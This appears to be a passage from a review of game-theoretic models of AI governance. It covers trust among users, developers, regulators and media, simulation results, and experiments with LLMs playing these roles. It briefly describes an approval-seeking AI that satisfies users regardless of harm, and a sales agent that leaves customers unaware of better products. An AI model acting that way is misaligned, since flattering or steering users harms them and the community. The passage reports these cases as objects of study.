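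Accurate guesses could also give developers a reason to be safe. If every commentator guesses and every user follows, developers still do better by being safe when $(1-2p_w)\,b_P > c_P$, which means the guesses must be right more than about 56% of the time. But a commentator that has not investigated can guess better than chance only if something about the developer's conduct is already common knowledge.

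Regulators become lax in Model I because they gain nothing by enforcing when commentators investigate. Users then adopt no unsafe products, so an enforcing regulator collects no catch reward, whatever its size, and a lax one loses no adoption income. Balabanova and colleagues concluded that reporting on developers can act as a "soft" form of regulation and make official regulation largely unnecessary. In their calculations for very large populations, however, enforcement could not have survived anyway. They set the catch reward at 1 and the sanction cost at 0.5, so when commentators guess, enforcing earns a regulator at most 0.25 on average and costs at least 0.5.

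If commentators guess instead of investigating, developers' safety depends on whether regulators enforce the rules. With enforcement, a safe developer gets 1.5 and an unsafe one 1.25, so developers would stay safe. With lax regulators, the unsafe developer gets 2, so developers would have an incentive to be unsafe. A society that let enforcement lapse because the press was investigating developers would therefore have no safeguard if newspapers cut their budgets and the investigations stopped.

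### Commentators who investigate regulators

In Model II the recommendation is to adopt when the regulator enforces and to decline when it is lax. Users who follow it behave like the discerning users of Alalawi and colleagues, and the good state is full cooperation, with investigating commentators behind it. Its stability needs three things:

$$c_I < p_w\,(b_I+c_w), \qquad u > c_P, \qquad b_R > c_R.$$

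The last two conditions are the ones for conditional trust with an accurate record, and the first is needed to have that record. If commentators only toss a coin, lax and enforcing regulators earn the same from adoption, so enforcing regulators no longer recover the cost of enforcement. When all developers are safe, a regulator gains from enforcing only if $xn$ exceeds $c_R/b_R$, which is again 12.5%.

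Reporting on developers thus works under weaker conditions than reporting on regulators, since it needs neither an adequate fine nor a regulator whose income depends on adoption. The preprint's numerical runs are consistent with this. The two models behaved alike except when an investigation cost 0.5, the reputational gain was 1 or 5, and enforcement cost 5. In those cases, commentators have a reason to investigate, but enforcement costs a regulator more than the 4 it earns. Developers still become safe in Model I, because the outcome there doesn't depend on the regulator. In Model II, the commentators truthfully report that every regulator is lax, and their followers adopt nothing, as discerning users did at the same enforcement cost.

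This comparison assumes that both investigations cost the same, which seems doubtful. A journalist judging a model's safety may need access to the developer's code, its test results or an employee willing to talk, whereas a records request may show whether an agency carried out its inspections. If investigating a developer cost 5 and investigating a regulator cost 0.5, with a reputational gain of 4, only investigating the regulator would be worthwhile. The case for investigating developers is therefore weakest where their products are hardest to examine, which is also where users most need help.

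Because the investigation cost is important, Balabanova and colleagues recommended that governments make institutions, as well as AI systems, more transparent. Lowering this cost helps in both models, but in Model II, enforcement that costs more than it earns remains a separate obstacle.

### Getting out of the no-adoption state

When unsafe AI does net harm, a state in which users do not adopt AI is also stable in both models. In this state, commentators guess, users ignore them, developers are unsafe and regulators are lax. It is stable because a user who began to follow recommendations would adopt an unsafe product half the time, and a commentator that began to investigate would have no readers.

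The two models differ in what a temporary subsidy for investigations could achieve. Suppose a foundation pays nearly all commentators to investigate. In Model I, commentators then almost never recommend an unsafe product, so their followers lose almost nothing while they wait for safe ones to appear. If more than 12.5% of users follow commentators, safe development becomes worthwhile and spreads. If more than 20% do and the reputational gain is 4, commentators keep investigating after the subsidy ends.

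The same subsidy is riskier in Model II, where followers can still end up with harmful AI and abandon it, as they could when a government pushed only regulators. Information about regulators does not protect users from harmful AI the way information about products does.

### What happens to reporting when nothing is wrong

In Model I, a commentator that guesses is wrong half the time, even in the good state, where every developer is safe. This assumption keeps the good state stable, but it is hard to defend. A commentator that knew most products were safe could recommend all of them without checking. It would be wrong only when a developer was unsafe, so its error rate would be $1-y$, where $y$ is the share of safe developers, and would fall to zero as $y$ rose to one.

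Putting this error rate into the payoffs brings back the inspection problem. If all users follow recommendations, investigating now pays only when

$$(1-y)(b_I+c_w) > c_I.$$

With a reputational gain of 4, a reputational loss of 1 and an investigation cost of 0.5, commentators do better by investigating than by giving routine praise only when more than 10% of developers are unsafe. Below that share, routine praise replaces investigation, and a cycle begins that resembles the one between enforcement and neglect. If unsafe AI still has some use, so that users keep following commentators, the populations circle around a point where 90% of developers are safe and 12.5% of commentators investigate.

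Average safety of 90% is respectable, but it is not a stable state. This difference also affects what a government could do. Cutting the investigation cost to 0.25 would raise average safety to 95%, whereas in the original model a lower cost makes no difference once the condition holds. One remedy would be to reward commentators more for exposing an unsafe developer than for confirming a safe one, which is arguably how journalism already works. But this would have the same weakness as rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers.

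### Media without a regulator

Users in the four-population model also cannot choose to adopt everything and ignore the news. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues included this option in a model they presented at an artificial life conference in Kyoto in October 2025. Their model has only users and developers, and no fines.

Cases in which press coverage changed what technology companies did motivated the model of users who rely on the media. After *The Guardian* reported that contractors for Apple were listening to recordings made by its voice assistant Siri, Apple apologised and began to ask users for permission. OpenAI dropped contract clauses that kept departing employees from criticising it after the news site *Vox* exposed them. These cases show that coverage can change a company's behaviour without a regulator. They are weaker evidence for the mechanism in the model, where the only pressure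 on a developer comes from users who read a report and decline the product.

The media in this model are services that users choose between, and they do not evolve. Good media identify a developer correctly with probability $q$ and charge the user a price $k$, the model's checking cost. Free media guess at random and are right half the time. The table gives the payoffs for $b_U = b_P = 0.4$, $c_P = 0.2$, $q = 0.9$ and $k = 0.05$. A user loses 0.8 from an unsafe product, twice the 0.4 gained from a safe one, so $\varepsilon = -2$.

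| User | User gets from safe developer | User gets from unsafe developer | Safe developer gets | Unsafe developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never adopts | 0 | 0 | $-c_P = -0.2$ | 0 |
| adopts everything | $b_U = 0.4$ | $\varepsilon b_U = -0.8$ | $b_P - c_P = 0.2$ | $b_P = 0.4$ |
| follows free media | $0.5\,b_U = 0.2$ | $0.5\,\varepsilon b_U = -0.4$ | $0.5\,b_P - c_P = 0$ | $0.5\,b_P = 0.2$ |
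| follows good media | $q b_U - k = 0.31$ | $(1-q)\,\varepsilon b_U - k = -0.13$ | $q b_P - c_P = 0.16$ | $(1-q)\,b_P = 0.04$ |

If all users follow good media, safe development pays when

$$(2q-1)\,b_P > c_P.$$

Here the left side is 0.32. A developer that turns unsafe still sells to the 10% of users whom the media misinform, and a safe developer loses 10% of its customers to false alarms, so media accuracy affects the incentive to be safe in two ways. With a safety cost of 0.2, good media must be right more than 75% of the time for the condition to hold. This is the same condition as for guessing commentators in Model I, with $q$ in place of $1-p_w$.

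Once developers are safe, a user who adopts everything gets 0.4, while one who pays for news and follows it gets 0.31. The price of the news accounts for 0.05 of the difference. The other 0.04 is the value of safe products that the media wrongly warned against, so some users would stop reading even if good media were free.

Users who follow free media get exactly half of what users who adopt everything get, so they never do better than both those who always adopt and those who never adopt. The same reasoning applies to outright bias, which Correia da Fonseca and colleagues left for future work. Readers of an outlet that praises every product behave like users who adopt everything, and readers of one that condemns every product behave like users who never adopt, so neither outlet puts any pressure on developers.

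Following good media is the best choice for users only while between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Below that range, users do better not to adopt at all, since even good media let some harmful products through. Above it, they do better to adopt everything. The range shrinks as the price rises and disappears at a price of about 0.21, roughly half of what a safe product is worth to a user.

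Safe development therefore never becomes permanent, and the populations keep cycling. By the averaging argument used for the other cycles, 88% of developers are safe and 62.5% of users follow good media on average over a full cycle. Doubling the price of news to 0.1 lowers average safety to 82%. Halving the safety cost to 0.1 leaves average safety unchanged but halves the readership of good media, to about 31%. As with fines in the inspection game, changing the developers' payoffs mostly affects how much others check on them.

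The cycle can also fail to start. In one pair of numerical runs with the values in the table, the populations cycled when half of developers were safe at the outset. When 45% were, users stopped adopting and all developers became unsafe. This no-adoption state is stable for every positive price and safety cost, although chance lets small simulated populations escape from it. With a price and a safety cost of 0.1 each, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points, and 38.6% of them led to collapse. (Their printed equations multiply each strategy's growth by one minus its own share, a factor that the standard replicator equations for four strategies lack. It does not affect the averages above, but it could change which starting points lead to collapse.)

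All the harm in this model falls on the product's user. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledged that it leaves out wider damage, such as biased decisions about minority groups or breaches of copyright. Users have no selfish reason to pay for news about harm to others, so the pressure on developers would be weaker in such cases than these results suggest.

### Users who learn from one another

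*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) asks whether word of mouth, which is free and needs no journalists, could lead a community to switch from an AI that seeks approval to one that tries to limit harm. It imagines a village with two genies. The first does whatever leaves the villager feeling that a wish has come true, and represents an AI trained to win its users' approval. The second considers the harm each wish might do to anyone in the village, and may then grant the wish, propose a different one or refuse. It represents an AI with a built-in audit.

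Developers and regulators make no choices here. The two AI systems compete for users, who occasionally compare notes and tend to switch to the system that seems better. At first the comparison is skewed. Users overrate the approval-seeking AI by an amount $M$, since it is good at seeming helpful, and they underrate the audited AI by $A_2$, because its questions and refusals look like stalling. Other people's experience gradually corrects both errors. If $X$ is the share of the community that uses the audited AI, its perceived advantage, in a slightly simplified form, is

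$$D(X) = G + W - M + A_1F_1(X) - A_2\,[1-F_2(X)].$$

$G$ is how much more useful the audited AI is to the individual, and is usually negative. $W$ is the value users place on the harm that the audited AI spares the community. $A_1$ is the part of the overrating that testimony can correct. $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the fractions of users who have received testimony about the approval-seeking AI and the audited AI, respectively, and both rise with $X$.

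Random switching makes a takeover by the audited AI more likely than the reverse when two conditions hold. First, $D$ must be negative when nobody uses the audited AI and positive when everybody does, which creates a tipping share $X^*$ in between. Second, $D(X) + D(1-X)$ must never be negative and sometimes be positive, so that the audited AI's advantage when it is common outweighs its disadvantage when it is rare.

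In one of the paper's settings, $M = 1$, $A_1 = 0.8$, $A_2 = 0.3$, $W = 1$ and $G = -0.1$, and testimony has convinced half of users by the time 30% of the community has switched. With one of the four threshold distributions that Lewis-Sandy tried, the formula gives a tipping share of about 23%. The result is sensitive to how well testimony exposes the approval-seeking AI. When Lewis-Sandy raised $A_2$ to 0.8, equal to $A_1$, the audited AI won in only a very narrow range of communities.

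A community in which everyone starts with the approval-seeking AI can reach the tipping share only if a few people try the other AI and, by luck, enough others copy them. The expected wait grows exponentially with the number of users who form independent opinions, and meanwhile the community uses up a limited resource, which could be computing power, trust or patience. Lewis-Sandy proved that the switch happens before the resource runs out only if the number of independent opinions lies between two limits. The lower limit is about four in the example. The upper limit grows only with the logarithm of the resource, so doubling that limit requires roughly squaring the amount of the resource. If a product has millions of users, they are therefore unlikely to switch in time by luck, and someone would have to deliberately move the first 23% to the other AI.

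Lewis-Sandy's other main result is that winning the market does not guarantee that the community is better off. The audit may weight kinds of harm differently from the community. In the paper's example, the villagers tell the second genie that they care most about honesty, so it refuses dishonest wishes but grants greedy ones, which harm the village years later. The audit score still improves every time. Once everyone has switched, nobody is left with a different experience to compare, and nothing in the model would reverse the choice. For the same reason, harm that appears only after adoption would persist even if the audit's weights were right.

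The first route to lock-in seems a less realistic danger than delayed harm. Users adopt an audited AI that does the community no good ($W = 0$) only if it is far more useful to them individually than the alternative, by about 0.8 in the representative cases, where $M$ is 1. Under the model's basic assumptions, however, the audited AI is never the more useful of the two. Lock-in through delayed harm does not require this advantage.

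The lock-in is permanent partly because of how the model records harm. Only the actions of people who use the approval-seeking AI add to the community's shared memory of harm, so harm done by the audited AI never enters it. Users can spontaneously try the audited AI when nobody else uses it, but they can't do the same with the approval-seeking AI. If users recorded harm from both AIs and occasionally tried the one they had abandoned, they could reverse a bad choice, though slowly.

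More basically, word of mouth depends on users recognising afterwards that they did not get what the AI promised. Lewis-Sandy assumes they can, which is reasonable for a program that crashes or a recipe that fails, but much less so for the virtual sales agent that Han, Perret and Powers described. Its customers may never learn that a better product was available, and those who don't will tell their neighbours that the agent was helpful.

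## Computer simulations with chance and learning

The equations for very large populations leave out chance, so when two states are stable, the starting mix of strategies alone determines which one the populations reach. In simulations with about a hundred members, copying errors and random trials of new strategies can move the populations out of a stable state. Researchers can then compare stable states by how much time the populations spend in each.

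### How likely one safe developer is to take over

Suppose all 100 developers build unsafe AI, every user adopts it and every regulator enforces. One developer then switches to safe development. It earns 3.5 while its peers earn 2.5, an advantage of 1. With a selection strength of 0.1, the ratio $q$ in the formula for the fixation probability is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905, and the chance that all the others end up copying the safe developer is

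$$\rho = \frac{1-q}{1-q^{100}} \approx \frac{0.0952}{0.99995} \approx 0.095.$$

With no advantage, the chance would be 0.01. In the opposite case, one unsafe developer appears among 99 safe ones. Now $q$ is $e^{0.1}$, about 1.105, and

$$\rho = \frac{q-1}{q^{100}-1} \approx \frac{0.105}{22{,}025} \approx 0.000005.$$

That is about five in a million, which makes the safe takeover some 20,000 times likelier than the unsafe one.

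The two probabilities depend heavily on the number of developers. With ten instead of 100, they are 15% and 6%, so an unsafe developer takes over quite often despite earning less. The market for the most advanced AI has closer to ten firms than 100.

### Catch rewards and discerning users in small populations

Alalawi and colleagues calculated how much time three populations of 100 spend at each corner as the catch reward rises, and described the patterns in words and charts. The percentages in the table below come from applying their copying rule to their payoffs, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ for unsafe AI that is still useful and $\varepsilon = -0.5$ for unsafe AI that does net harm. Each cell gives the percentage of time that users adopt, followed by the percentage of time that developers are safe.

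| Enforcement cost | Unsafe AI is | Users' trust | Reward 0 | Reward 2 | Reward 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | useful | unconditional | 100 / 1 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 75 |
| 0.5 | harmful | unconditional | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 0.5 | useful | conditional | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 0.5 | harmful | conditional | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 5 | useful | unconditional | 100 / 1 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 1 |
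| 5 | harmful | unconditional | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | useful | conditional | 0 / 1 | 22 / 32 | 34 / 49 |
| 5 | harmful | conditional | 0 / 1 | 6 / 9 | 8 / 12 |

When enforcement costs little and unsafe AI is useful, a reward of 2 sets off the cycle of enforcement and neglect. The populations spend 33% of the time at full cooperation, 33% with safe developers and lax regulators, and 17% in each of the two states where users adopt unsafe AI. Average safety is close to the two thirds that the equations give for very large populations, but increasing the reward improves safety less than it does in the equations. Safety cannot rise above about 78% however large the reward, because a larger reward only shortens the time that regulators take to start enforcing. Developers still need time to become safe, and regulators still become lax afterwards.

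In very large populations, doubling the fine to 3 leaves average safety unchanged because regulators enforce less often. In these simulations, however, it raises safety from 66% to 73% because developers who face enforcement switch to safety sooner. Ishikawa and Fontanari's work on the inspection game in finite populations is consistent with this result.

In the second row, users in the small populations adopt only about 1% of the time. In the analysis of large populations, a reward of 2 was enough to keep users adopting even when unsafe AI did net harm. The results differ because the simulations assume that random trials of a new strategy are rare, so one population finishes changing before another starts. All 100 developers therefore turn unsafe before any regulator tries enforcing. A user who then stops adopting gains 2, while a regulator who enforces gains only 1, so users usually leave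 first. Real regulators could respond while some developers were still safe, so this result understates how well catch rewards work.

When users trust conditionally, enforcement is cheap and unsafe AI is harmful, either full cooperation or low trust can persist in large populations, depending on where they start. Simulating chance in small populations helps to compare these stable states. Discerning users can take over by luck while regulators are lax. Small populations that start with no adoption need about 1,100 random trials to reach full cooperation and roughly a million to lose it again.

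This result depends on having 100 developers. With ten, and nothing else changed, full cooperation lasts only 26% of the time if unsafe AI is harmful, and 71% if it is useful. Still with ten developers, but with selection ten times as strong, the figure for harmful AI returns to about 99%. Whether conditional trust would work in a market with few firms therefore depends on how reliably those firms copy the highest earner.

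Alalawi and colleagues found that conditional trust reduces adoption when enforcement costs 5 and unsafe AI is still useful. In the table, even a reward of 5 brings adoption back only to 34%, and half of the AI that users then adopt is unsafe. Their average payoff is about 1, compared with about 2 under unconditional trust. (One sentence in the preprint places this low-risk case at $\varepsilon$ below zero, but the argument around it only makes sense for $\varepsilon$ above zero.)

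### Honest and self-interested commentators

Balabanova and colleagues first assumed that commentators always investigated and reported truthfully. When commentators reported on developers, users followed their reports, developers built safe AI and regulators were lax. Based on the model's payoffs, the population would be in this state about 99% of the time if enforcement costs 0.5. When commentators reported on regulators, the results resembled those for discerning users. Full cooperation prevailed over a wide range of settings, except when enforcement cost 5 and unsafe AI was still useful.

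Honest reporting on developers keeps users who follow it away from unsafe products, so it also gets the populations out of the no-adoption state faster. Leaving that state takes about 300 random trials, compared with about 1,100 for reporting on regulators when unsafe AI is harmful.

They then let commentators also copy one another. In the main runs, an investigation cost 5, which they considered less realistic than 0.5 but a harder test for honest reporting. A guess was wrong half the time. Because $\varepsilon$ was 0.2, users gained a little even from unsafe AI and kept following the recommendations. Honest reporting collapsed when commentators gained little reputation from a correct report and lost little from a wrong one. At this cost and error rate, investigating is better than guessing only if the gain and the loss add up to more than 10.

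If both are zero, all commentators guess at random and, given the payoffs, developers are unsafe about four fifths of the time. Whom the commentators are supposed to investigate then makes no difference, because a random guess about a developer is as uninformative as one about a regulator. Once reputation was valuable enough, regulators were again lax when commentators reported on developers, but kept enforcing when commentators reported on regulators. Balabanova and colleagues reported very similar results for an investigation cost of 0.5.

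### Media without a regulator, agent by agent

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues simulated individual users and developers instead of calculating takeover probabilities. Each run had 100 users and 50 developers, all starting with random strategies. At each step, one user and one developer could change strategy. Usually, each compared their average payoff over many encounters with that of a random peer and sometimes copied the peer's strategy. Otherwise, with a probability of 1% for users and 2% for developers, they tried a new strategy at random. Each run lasted 500 generations, and the results are averages over 100 runs, excluding the first tenth of each.

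The main measure was the average cooperation rate, which is the mean of the share of developers who build safe AI and the share of encounters in which users adopt an AI system. It can mislead, because a society in which everybody adopts unsafe AI scores 0.5.

Cooperation broke down if good media were too inaccurate or too expensive, or if safety cost too much. With media that were right 90% of the time and a product worth 0.4 to each side, cooperation survived up to a price of about 0.35 for news and a safety cost of about 0.25. These limits come from the equations for large populations. The agent-based runs followed the same pattern, but the changes near the limits were more gradual.

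The price limit seems too high, since following good media is never a user's best choice at prices above about 0.21. Even perfectly accurate media would be worth at most 0.27. The averages may include an early period before paying readers disappeared, and in the agent-based runs random trials kept producing a few new paying readers. The payoffs imply stricter limits for the long run. Good media must be right more than 69% of the time at a price of 0.1, and more than 87.5% at a price of 0.2.

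The cycle between paying for news and adopting everything appeared in the agent-based runs too, although readers of good media never became the majority. What changed was the fate of societies that started badly. In the large-population equations, many starting points led to permanent collapse, and the average cooperation rate over all starting points was only 0.54. The simulated populations consistently escaped even when every user refused AI and every developer was unsafe at the start. (Safety cost 0.1 and news 0.05 in those runs.)

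This escape is encouraging, but it depends on the population being small. A handful of safe developers can become common by luck in a population of 50, but much less easily in one of thousands. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also wrote that their results held for exploration rates of at least 0.1, well above the 0.01 and 0.02 used in their main runs. If that figure is not a misprint, it is unclear how robust the main results are.

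### The price of checking

For users who pay to check developers, Bashir and colleagues ran the calculation with 100 users, 100 developers and relationships of ten rounds. Unsafe AI did mild harm ($\varepsilon = -0.2$), and safety cost developers 0.5. They found that adoption fell as checking became more expensive and rose with the fine. Their payoffs and copying rule give these percentages, again with adoption before safe development:

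| Checking cost | Fine 0.1 | Fine 0.5 | Fine 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79 / 75 | 85 / 83 | 99 / 99 |
| 0.5 | 20 / 17 | 30 / 27 | 92 / 91 |
| 1 | 5 / 4 | 10 / 8 | 80 / 80 |

A low checking cost can nearly replace a fine. When the checking cost is 0.1, developers are safe three quarters of the time, even though the fine is only a fifth of what safety costs them. When the fine is 1, the checking cost matters much less, and users who adopt without checking become the most common type of user.

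With a checking cost of 0.5 and a fine of 0.1, safe development repeatedly collapses and recovers in very large populations. In populations of 100, it often fails to recover. Users stop adopting AI when safe development collapses, and few try it again because a check now costs more than most users can expect to gain from it. These populations spend about 80% of their time with no adoption and unsafe developers.

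Bashir and colleagues compared these results with those from a version of the model that had no trusting or distrusting users, only tit-for-tat users and those who always or never adopt. The trust-based strategies raised adoption at every checking cost. When the checking cost and the fine were both 0.1, the increase ranged from 37% to 79%, depending on the payoffs.

Most of that increase comes from having more strategies that check and has little to do with trust. A user who experiments picks one of the other strategies at random, so adding two that check makes the user more likely to pick one that checks. Listing tit-for-tat three times, under three different names, would by itself raise adoption from 37% to 75%. The benefit of trust is clearer when the checking cost is high. At a cost of 0.5, adoption is about 4% without the trust-based strategies, 9% with two extra copies of tit-for-tat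 instead and 20% with the trust-based strategies themselves.

When unsafe AI was mildly useful instead of harmful ($\varepsilon = 0.2$), most users adopted it with or without the trust-based strategies, and safety depended on a strong fine.

### Users and developers who learn from experience

Copying requires users to know how well others are doing. Bashir and colleagues dropped this requirement in a further set of simulations, in which each of 100 users and 100 developers learned only from its own results. They used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate $Q$ of what each strategy pays. After using a strategy and receiving a payoff $R$, it updates the estimate:

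$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(R - Q).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.05, so each result moved the estimate a twentieth of the way towards the new payoff. An agent normally chose the strategy with the highest estimate, but picked one at random 1% of the time. Users and developers met in random pairs and played ten rounds together. The fine was 0.1 and the checking cost ranged from 0 to 2. The results are averages over 50 simulations.

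When checking was free, developers learned to be safe, and users split about evenly among tit-for-tat, trusting and distrusting strategies, with fewer who always adopted. As the cost of checking rose to 1, more users adopted without checking, but enough trusting users remained to keep developers safe, because trusting users save more than half of the checking cost once a developer has behaved well. At a cost of 1.5, more developers became unsafe and more users stayed away. At 2, trusting and tit-for-tat users disappeared, and the simulations ended with unsafe developers and almost no adoption.

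Safety was therefore much more robust than under copying, where developers were safe only 4% of the time with a checking cost of 1 and the same fine. The likely reason is that learners keep several strategies in use at once, and an unsafe developer loses many sales even if only a small group of users checks. Under copying, when random trials are rare, nearly all users behave alike most of the time, and they have no protection when nobody checks.

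Results under other learning settings support this. When agents explored 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of developers were still safe at a checking cost of 2, although most users adopted without checking. At this exploration rate, random choice alone makes about 6% of users check at any moment. When nearly all other users adopt unconditionally, about 12% checking is enough to make safety the better choice for developers, so exploration provides about half of the checking needed. With faster learning ($\alpha = 0.2$), users instead stopped checking sooner, and all developers were unsafe at a cost of 1.5. When exploration was also lowered to 0.1%, all developers were unsafe at a cost of 1.

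Learning from one's own results may describe a national regulator better than copying others does. But these simulations had no regulators that made choices, so they don't show whether a regulator that learned this way would keep enforcing.

### How common stable states are in random games

All of these results start from payoffs that the researchers chose. Song and colleagues instead drew each payoff at random from a normal distribution. They did this a million times for two populations and a million times for three, with two strategies in each population. Members earned payoffs from meeting in pairs, both within their own population and with members of the others.

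| Number of stable states | Two populations | Three populations |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| one | 64.7% | 57.3% |
| two or more | 34.6% | 41.4% |

In more than two fifths of the three-population games, the outcome depended on the starting point. The dependence on history seen in many of the trust models is therefore not specific to their payoffs. An equilibrium with both strategies present in all three populations existed in 9% of the games and was stable in only 1%.

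A catch reward produces a game with no stable state whenever unsafe AI is useful and the fine and reward are large enough, even though such games look rare in these figures. The trust game differs in structure from the games in the figures. In the trust game, a user, a developer and a regulator meet as a group of three, and nobody earns anything from members of their own population, so only corners can be stable.

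With random payoffs, each player is equally likely to prefer either of its two choices in any situation. A corner is stable if all three players prefer to stay there, so any one corner, including full cooperation, has a one in eight chance of being stable. Counting the possible combinations across all eight corners gives no stable state in 23% of games, one in 54% and two or more in 22%. Endless cycling is therefore a fairly ordinary result of leaving out competition within the populations.

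Using random payoffs also involves choosing what to randomize. Song and colleagues found that a fully mixed equilibrium existed in 22% of games when they drew the payoffs at random, but in only 8% when they drew the coefficients of the two-population equations, which are derived from those payoffs. Real incentives are not random, since safety almost always costs something and a fine never benefits the firm that pays it.

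### Assumptions that simulation cannot test

A simulation can show what follows from a set of payoffs, but not whether firms, regulators and users face those payoffs. If the enforcement cost is 5 instead of 0.5, conditional trust prevents adoption instead of securing safe AI almost all the time, and running more simulations cannot establish which cost is right. Nor can it establish the strength of selection, which determined whether full cooperation survived among ten developers. None of these papers estimates that strength from the behaviour of firms or regulators.

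The time shares are also measured in random trials of new strategies, not in years. A million trials could take centuries or a few years, depending on how often organisations experiment. The calculation assumes that trials are rare, so it becomes inaccurate if organisations experiment often. AI companies change their products and policies constantly, often in response to what regulators and rivals are doing.

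The populations in every simulation here are also completely mixed, so any user is equally likely to meet any developer. Alalawi and colleagues pointed out that real users choose their AI system and that companies may relocate to avoid burdensome rules. They suggested modelling regulatory blocs as competing, loosely connected islands. This could change the results in either direction. Users who can choose their developer would punish an unsafe one faster, but developers could escape the fine altogether by choosing their regulator.

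## Experiments with language models as the players

The users, developers and regulators in these simulations follow fixed copying or learning rules that depend only on payoffs. A large language model can instead play one of these roles by reading a plain-language description of the game and choosing an action. Its choice may reflect what it learned in training about regulators and technology firms. In 2025, researchers ran two experiments in which language models played the trust game, one with three roles and one that added a commentator.

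### From a payoff table to a prompt

*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) presented the software that both experiments used. A researcher writes two files. The first lists the payoffs, the agents' names, the number of rounds and the language model to use, and the second describes the game, with gaps for these details. In each round, the software fills the gaps, adds the history of earlier rounds and sends the resulting prompt to each agent. It then records the choices and calculates the payoffs. The researcher can also include a sentence in the prompt that gives an agent a personality, such as "selfish".

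Balabanova and colleagues published the prompt for their four-role game. It begins by briefly describing an AI ecosystem and each role's two options. For example, the regulator either lets developers regulate themselves or requires verification before deployment, and the developer is either fast or cautious. The agent then learns its role and that it must choose between "Option A" and "Option B". Sixteen lines list all four players' payoffs for every combination of choices, 64 numbers in total. The prompt ends with instructions to maximise rewards and output only the choice, so the agent has no room to write down any working.

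Balabanova and colleagues used neutral labels because different models might interpret a word like "trust" differently. But the prompt never defines the labels, and the order of its opening sketch is misleading. For the regulator, the sketch lists self-regulation before verification, while Option A means enforcing. The developer's and user's options are also reversed, and only the commentator's match the sketch. An agent can work out the right meanings from the payoffs, but a regulator agent that relied on the sketch's order would pick Option B when trying to enforce, and would be counted as lax.

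The agents in these experiments do not copy one another. In a one-round game, each run draws fresh answers from the same model, so a choice that scored poorly is no less likely in the next run. In a ten-round game, the same agents can respond to earlier rounds, but they have no peers to imitate. If 80% of GPT-4o's regulators enforced, that figure would describe GPT-4o's tendency under one prompt, whereas an 80% share in the stationary distribution results from strategies repeatedly taking over a population. The two results can therefore be compared in direction but not in size.

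### One round with three roles

The FAIRGAME team and other members of the workshop that produced the original three-population model had GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both released in 2024, play that model's game. They set the enforcement cost at 0.5 or 5 and the risk factor at −0.1 or 0.2, varied the catch reward, and ran the game with unconditional and with conditional trust. The table compares the language models' main tendencies in one-round games with the equations' results for no catch reward.

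| Users' trust | Enforcement cost | Equations | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unconditional | 0.5 | unsafe adoption or no adoption | leans towards full cooperation | leans towards full cooperation |
| unconditional | 5 | unsafe adoption or no adoption | less cooperative | full cooperation |
| conditional | 0.5 | usually full cooperation | more trust and compliance | no adoption |
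| conditional | 5 | no adoption | more trust and compliance | no adoption |

Conditional trust raised adoption, safety and enforcement with GPT-4o but led to no adoption with Mistral Large, whether the enforcement cost was low or high. The equations predict the first result only when the cost is low and the second only when it is high, so neither model reproduced the shift between outcomes that matters most in the theory.

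The team described the LLM agents as more pessimistic than the players in the equations. This fits Mistral Large under conditional trust when the enforcement cost is low, but the agents were too optimistic in the games with unconditional trust. In these games, a regulator is worse off enforcing when everyone else cooperates, whatever the catch reward. At an enforcement cost of 5, it gets −1 instead of 4, but Mistral Large's regulators still tended to enforce.

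Its users' choices are just as hard to explain by payoffs. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a discerning user never does worse than one who declines. With $\varepsilon = -0.1$, a discerning user can lose at most 0.4, and declining is better only if fewer than about 9% of developers are safe. An agent certain that the regulator would be lax could still decline, since it would get 0 whether it declined or was discerning, but that belief is not part of the payoff table.

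### Ten rounds and assigned personalities

When the same three GPT-4o agents played ten rounds, developers and regulators cooperated often at first but less over time, while users' trust was low throughout. Full cooperation was more common when the cost of enforcement was low, unsafe AI was less risky and the catch reward was small. High enforcement costs led to more refusals and more unsafe development, although regulators enforced more often as the catch reward rose.

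Larger catch rewards also made GPT-4o's users less trusting when the cost of enforcement was low. This is odd because the reward is not part of a user's payoff, and if it affects users at all, it should reassure them by giving regulators a reason to enforce. Perhaps the agents took a large reward as a sign that violations were common, but they may instead have been confused about whose payoff it belonged to, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

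Mistral Large's agents cooperated less in the early rounds and then recovered. Full cooperation was common even with conditional trust, where the same model had refused to adopt in one-round games. The main alternative was that users trusted while developers were unsafe and regulators lax. (The team's closing discussion describes users as withholding trust in repeated games with conditional trust, which does not fit these results.)

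The team suggested that repetition reduces the influence of training data, so that GPT-4o's play comes closer to what the payoffs alone would produce. Cooperation may also fall because players retaliate against one another. Over ten rounds with the same partners, a user can punish a lax regulator by refusing to adopt in the next round, and the others can retaliate too. The equations for one-off encounters do not describe this behaviour. Classifying the sequences of moves would help to distinguish the two explanations. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) did so for LLM agents in a public goods game, using machine learning to recognise their strategies.

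In another set of one-round games, one agent at a time received one of two contrasting personalities, and the other two had none. Trust was conditional, the cost of enforcement was 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ was −0.1. Non-adoption became the main outcome with both models. Trust sometimes remained when the user had a risk-taking personality or, with GPT-4o, when the regulator had a personality.

This was a large change for GPT-4o, since conditional trust had promoted adoption when no agent had a personality. Opposite personalities mostly pushed in the same direction, which is suspicious. The presence of the extra sentence may have mattered more than its content, and a neutral sentence of the same length would have tested this. The team took the similarity between the two models as a sign that fixing the personalities makes results more repeatable. That may be so, but both models produced an outcome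 that the equations do not predict when enforcement costs are low, and the similarity alone doesn't make that outcome a better forecast.

### Adding commentators

Balabanova and colleagues used the same two language models for their four-role game, which had one round, no personalities and no communication. The commentator can investigate the developer in Model I and the regulator in Model II.

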